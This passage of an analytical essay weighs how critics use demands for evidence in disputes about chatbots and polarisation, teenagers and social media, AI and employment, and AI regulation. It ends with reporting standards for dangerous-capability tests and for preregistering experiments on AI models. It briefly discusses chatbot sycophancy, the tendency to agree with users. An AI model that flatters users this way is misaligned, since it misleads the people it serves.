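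Rosen-Birch rightly objected to this assumption. The persuasion study that Burn-Murdoch cited for it tested chatbots instructed to persuade, so it does not support a general shift of 20 percent. Rosen-Birch also accused him of "completely ignoring" sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. But Burn-Murdoch had written that his result held after he accounted for sycophancy, even when the chatbots knew a user's politics. Critics can question whether his adjustment was adequate, but he did consider the problem. Rosen-Birch also claimed that chatbots tell people what they want to hear in ways that go "far beyond" social media's echo chambers, but gave no measurement for that comparison.

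The psychologists Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, asked readers to treat the optimistic view with "scrutiny, not credulity". They predicted that chatbots will become more divisive as companies sell advertising and need to keep people chatting. The mechanism is plausible, but they didn't say how much more divisive chatbots will become, or by when. They could predict, for example, that by the end of 2027 chatbots with advertising will endorse users' political grievances more often than chatbots without it.

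Neither reply called Burn-Murdoch's claim unfalsifiable, and a trial with real people could refute it. Researchers could give an ordinary chatbot to a random half of the participants for eight weeks, as Velez and colleagues did with their chatbot, and compare the spread of opinion in the two groups. If the chatbot gave everyone the same answer and people moved a fifth of the way towards it, the spread would shrink by a fifth. With 1,000 people in each group, the trial would very probably detect even a reduction of a tenth.

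### The case for a strict standard

People who give vague warnings never have to withdraw them, and governments may act on them anyway. Iscenko and Curto Millet warned that misdiagnosing young workers' troubles would lead to "inappropriate remedies". If high interest rates caused the fall in hiring, teaching young accountants to use AI will not bring the jobs back. The psychologist Candice Odgers made a similar argument about teenagers in 2024. In a passage quoted in After Babel's *New Study Finds Most Experts Share Concerns About the Effects of Smartphones*, she wrote that a generation in crisis needs evidence-based solutions, but that people were spending their time "telling stories that are unsupported by research".

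A strict standard may also prevent a new field from repeating old mistakes. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From social media to artificial intelligence*, expect a lot of research on what AI does to children. They argue that researchers should first fix the weaknesses that led people to misunderstand the harms of social media, and should interpret new findings in a "measured, incremental" way. Przybylski, who ran the preregistered survey on violent video games, is a co-author.

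The same standard has to apply to claims of harmlessness. Przybylski and three colleagues wrote in 2024 that most scholars had "reached consensus" that concerns about general social media use did not seem warranted, and they asked whether it would be prudent to stop funding research into effects that the evidence suggested were absent. To support this position, they would need to rule out effects large enough to matter, including among girls and other groups people had specifically worried about.

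### Tobacco and the demand for proof

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, writing that the approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should leave existing rules alone until they understood AI's "marginal risks", the risks it adds to those of ordinary computer systems.

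Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that such a high threshold leads governments to neglect certain risks. Companies disclose selectively, and researchers study what is easy to measure. Some dangers also produce no evidence until they cause harm. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth, and its good record helped engineers disregard warnings.

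They also point out that industries have used the demand for evidence to delay regulation. They print three remarks and invite readers to guess the source of each. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from members of Congress who opposed the California bill. The remarks are hard to tell apart. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run a campaign of this kind and later regretted it. He wrote, "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

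The tobacco precedent shows that people can demand evidence in bad faith, but that doesn't make every such demand unreasonable, since an honest scientist facing weak evidence would use much the same words. In 1965 the evidence was already strong, and the US Surgeon General had concluded a year earlier that smoking causes lung cancer. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the warnings proved right: tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. A fair count would include alarms that proved largely unfounded. In 2013 two Oxford researchers estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. INET points out that employment records up to 2024 did not support the fears that followed.

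Casper and colleagues want governments to take evidence into account. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition labels on packets is a process rule. Uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require labels, because they produce information. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, such as registering advanced models, reporting incidents, having outsiders assess risks and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of them, and Britain and the United States had each adopted only one, a government institute for AI.

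This answers Newsom and Casado well because it meets their demand for evidence instead of dismissing it. However, Casper and colleagues call the cost of some unneeded paperwork "practically negligible" without measuring it. A government could limit that cost by deciding in advance when to drop a rule, for example if five years of incident reports changed no one's estimate of the risks.

### Research that arrives too late

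Amy Orben, who leads the Bradford trial, and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University argue that research on digital harm is stuck in a cycle. According to the University of Cambridge's account of their Science paper, companies release products quickly and leave much of the safety research to outside scientists who have little money or data. Good evidence comes too late for governments to use, and without the threat of regulation, companies have even less reason to pay for research. Matias adds that some executives have allegedly refused to fund safety research without causal evidence "which they also decline to fund".

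They propose "minimum viable evidence", a lower threshold of evidence that researchers and policymakers would agree on for starting to test a remedy. They would run those tests while others were still studying the harm. Panels of experts or members of the public could set the threshold, and would lower it if a company obstructed research or hid its own safety tests.

The proposal makes it easier to start a test, but not to declare that a harm is real. Orben's trial in Bradford already works this way, since it tests a limit on social media before researchers have agreed that social media makes teenagers anxious. The rule about obstruction is a sensible incentive, but a company may hide data to protect a trade secret as well as to conceal harm, so secrecy is poor evidence of an effect's size.

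Orben and Matias also want public registries where people can report harm from technology, as drivers' crash reports already inform car safety. A registry could help researchers spot a new kind of harm early, but they could not use it to tell how common the harm is or whether technology caused it, because people who already blame their phones would be more likely to report.

### When the company has the data and the money

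A company can influence what scientists believe by making the published evidence one-sided, even if no one fakes results or changes a conclusion. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, explain that it can keep unwelcome findings private, report only the safety measures that worked, and fund academics whose honest work already suits it. Those academics then publish more and gain influence, while others with less convenient results struggle to get funding.

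Bak-Coleman and colleagues also accuse Meta's researchers of using looser statistical rules for good news than for bad. In one internal study of benefits to wellbeing, a p-value below 0.1 was enough. In the 2020 election project, the effect of leaving Facebook on votes had a p-value of 0.015 but missed the stricter, adjusted threshold. (They call this a 2.6 percent reduction in votes for Trump, but it was a shift of 0.026 on a scale from −1 to 1.)

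The comparison is a fair reason to want one rule for benefits and harms, but it does not show that anyone chose the stricter rule to hide harm. The election researchers registered their rule in advance, and they reported an improvement in emotional state among people who left Facebook, a result Meta is unlikely to have wanted.

Supporters of the theory of industry influence also need to say what result would count against it. Otherwise they could treat every reassuring result from a company as a sign of influence and every unwelcome one as an exception. Researchers could compare company-funded and independent studies of the same question, as others have done with medicines, and say beforehand how small a difference would count against the theory.

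Better access to data would help either way, and even people who had asked for strong evidence now recommend it. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 others wrote that far-reaching AI policy should meet a high standard of evidence. They proposed four milestones, including a list of possible risks. Casper and colleagues called the milestones "unworkably vague" because nobody could tell when researchers had reached them, in effect asking the people who demanded evidence for a failure condition. They also noted that five of the 17 had not disclosed their ties to industry.

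In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani, Arora and colleagues gave a more definite answer, that policy should speed up the production of evidence. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani explained that, to do this, companies would disclose how they reduce risks, let outsiders test their models before release, and publish the results along with how much time and access the testers had. The law would protect researchers who test a product in good faith. He also acknowledged that people have used the desire for evidence to block regulation.

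These proposals overlap heavily with the 15 measures. One of the 20 people who made the proposals is Arvind Narayanan, whom Casper and colleagues quote among those who resist acting on speculative risks. The two camps therefore agree on much of what governments should do first, but they disagree about how much evidence should come before a ban or a limit on what developers may build.

### Believing a harm and acting on it

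A survey of experts on teenagers and phones shows why people can agree about the evidence and still disagree about what to do. According to After Babel, Haidt's newsletter, researchers led by Valerio Capraro asked 137 experts whether each of 26 claims from *The Anxious Generation* was probably true or probably false. More experts chose "probably true" than "probably false" for all 26 claims, and a majority chose it for 23. The researchers then drafted statements about the evidence for each claim and revised them until nearly everyone could accept them.

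The agreed statements were much more cautious than the individual answers. Most of the experts thought an enforced age limit of 16 for social media would probably benefit teenagers, but the group agreed that these answers "should be interpreted as opinions rather than definitive, evidence-based conclusions". The two positions are consistent, because a person can think a policy will probably help and also think nobody has tested it properly.

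The survey contradicts the claim that scholars had agreed there was little to worry about. It is weaker evidence that Haidt is right. Many of the claims in it are only that heavy phone use "can cause" problems such as lost sleep, which would be true if it happened to a few teenagers. When the researchers asked about the overall effect on adolescents, 67 percent of the experts said it depends on the context, and 26 percent called it negative. Haidt's team helped refine the claims, and After Babel concedes that sceptics may have been less willing to take part.

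After Babel proposes a different standard of proof for each kind of decision. Scientists who want near-certainty can use the standard of a criminal trial, "beyond a reasonable doubt". Legislators should ask which side is probably right, as a jury does in a civil case. Parents can take precautions even if harm is less likely than not.

This is right to separate belief from action, but the threshold for acting depends more on costs than on who is deciding. Let p be the probability that a measure would prevent harm, B the value of the harm it would then prevent, and C the cost of the measure. Acting is worthwhile on average if:

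p × B > C, or p > C / B

Suppose a measure would prevent harm worth 10 units if the claim behind it is true. If the measure costs 2 units, a probability above 20 percent that the claim is true justifies it. If it costs 8, the probability has to be above 80 percent. Legislators can therefore justify a cheap, easily reversed rule on weaker evidence than a criminal court would accept, but an expensive ban may need more than the balance of probability. Waiting for the results of a research trial can also be the best choice if they will come soon and little harm will happen in the meantime.

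The calculation works only if people examine the drawbacks of acting as carefully as the harm. After Babel's writers call the costs and risks of Haidt's reforms "minimal", an empirical claim that a teenager whose only close friends are online might dispute. A decision to act also doesn't settle what is true. A government that sets an age limit because it sees a 40 percent chance of benefit still believes the limit will probably not work, and it should say so and plan to find out whether it does.

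### Five questions for judging a demand

These disputes suggest five questions to ask when a critic says that a study or a claim doesn't meet the standard.

1. **Does the demand fit the kind of study?** Stanković and colleagues asked for more participants and a full account of the brain analysis, which suits a claim about differences between groups. The same request would not suit the UK government's interviews with families, which could show that a curfew was unworkable without any statistics.
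2. **Does the critic also put it to the rival claim, including "no effect"?** Iscenko and Curto Millet required the AI explanation to match the month in which hiring fell, but they set no date by which hiring should recover under their own.
3. **Could anyone run the design asked for?** The call for experiments that treat whole communities alike passes, since platforms already run such tests. Nobody can randomly assign AI to a country's employers, so a critic of the payroll study should ask for something researchers can supply, as Smith did when he asked for a reason stated beforehand.
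4. **Does it concern belief or action?** Newsom and Casado were talking about action, so they also needed to weigh the cost of waiting. A critic who cites unchanged wellbeing in Australia has evidence about the law, but very little about the harm claim.
5. **Has the critic said what result would satisfy them?** Stanković and colleagues at least said how many participants a better study would need. Rosen-Birch listed faults in the Financial Times analysis but did not describe a result that would persuade him that chatbots moderate opinion.

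A critic who does badly on these questions may still have found a real flaw. The formula in the Financial Times column assumes that people are persuaded, whatever Rosen-Birch believes about echo chambers. The questions about rival claims and satisfying results are most useful for deciding whether to accept the critic's alternative.

### The same demands on AI research

Researchers have begun to ask for failure conditions in tests of AI models themselves. Companies test whether a new model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and many publish the results when they release it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites Popper in proposing a standard for these reports. Its checklist covers whether the company gives "'falsification' conditions for its conclusions" and whether it registered them in advance. It also covers which results would "rule in" or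 "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether the report predicts how models will perform in the near future.

For example, a company might agree before testing to withdraw its conclusion that a model is safe if the model outscores trained biologists. STREAM covers the quality of the report, not the quality of the test, so a company could comply by naming a condition that no current model would meet, but outsiders could then see how weak the condition was. Where details might help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the company show them to an independent body, which would publish a statement about them.

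Experiments in which AI models take the place of people have a different problem. Researchers can repeat them in seconds for pennies, so they can run many versions and report only some. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Vaccaro ran the experiment in 2,430 ways, varying the model, the instructions, the treatment of outlying answers and other choices. Depending on which versions a researcher reported, the models would appear to show strong anchoring, none or the reverse. Readers likewise can't tell how much Burn-Murdoch's result depended on the instructions he gave his simulated users.

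Vaccaro proposes that researchers register the exact model, the full wording of the instructions and the rules for discarding answers, and disclose how many versions they tried first. That would help, but registration proves less here than in a trial with people, because a researcher could run the whole experiment in an afternoon, register the version that worked and run it again. One safeguard would be to register the prediction and then test it on a model released afterwards.
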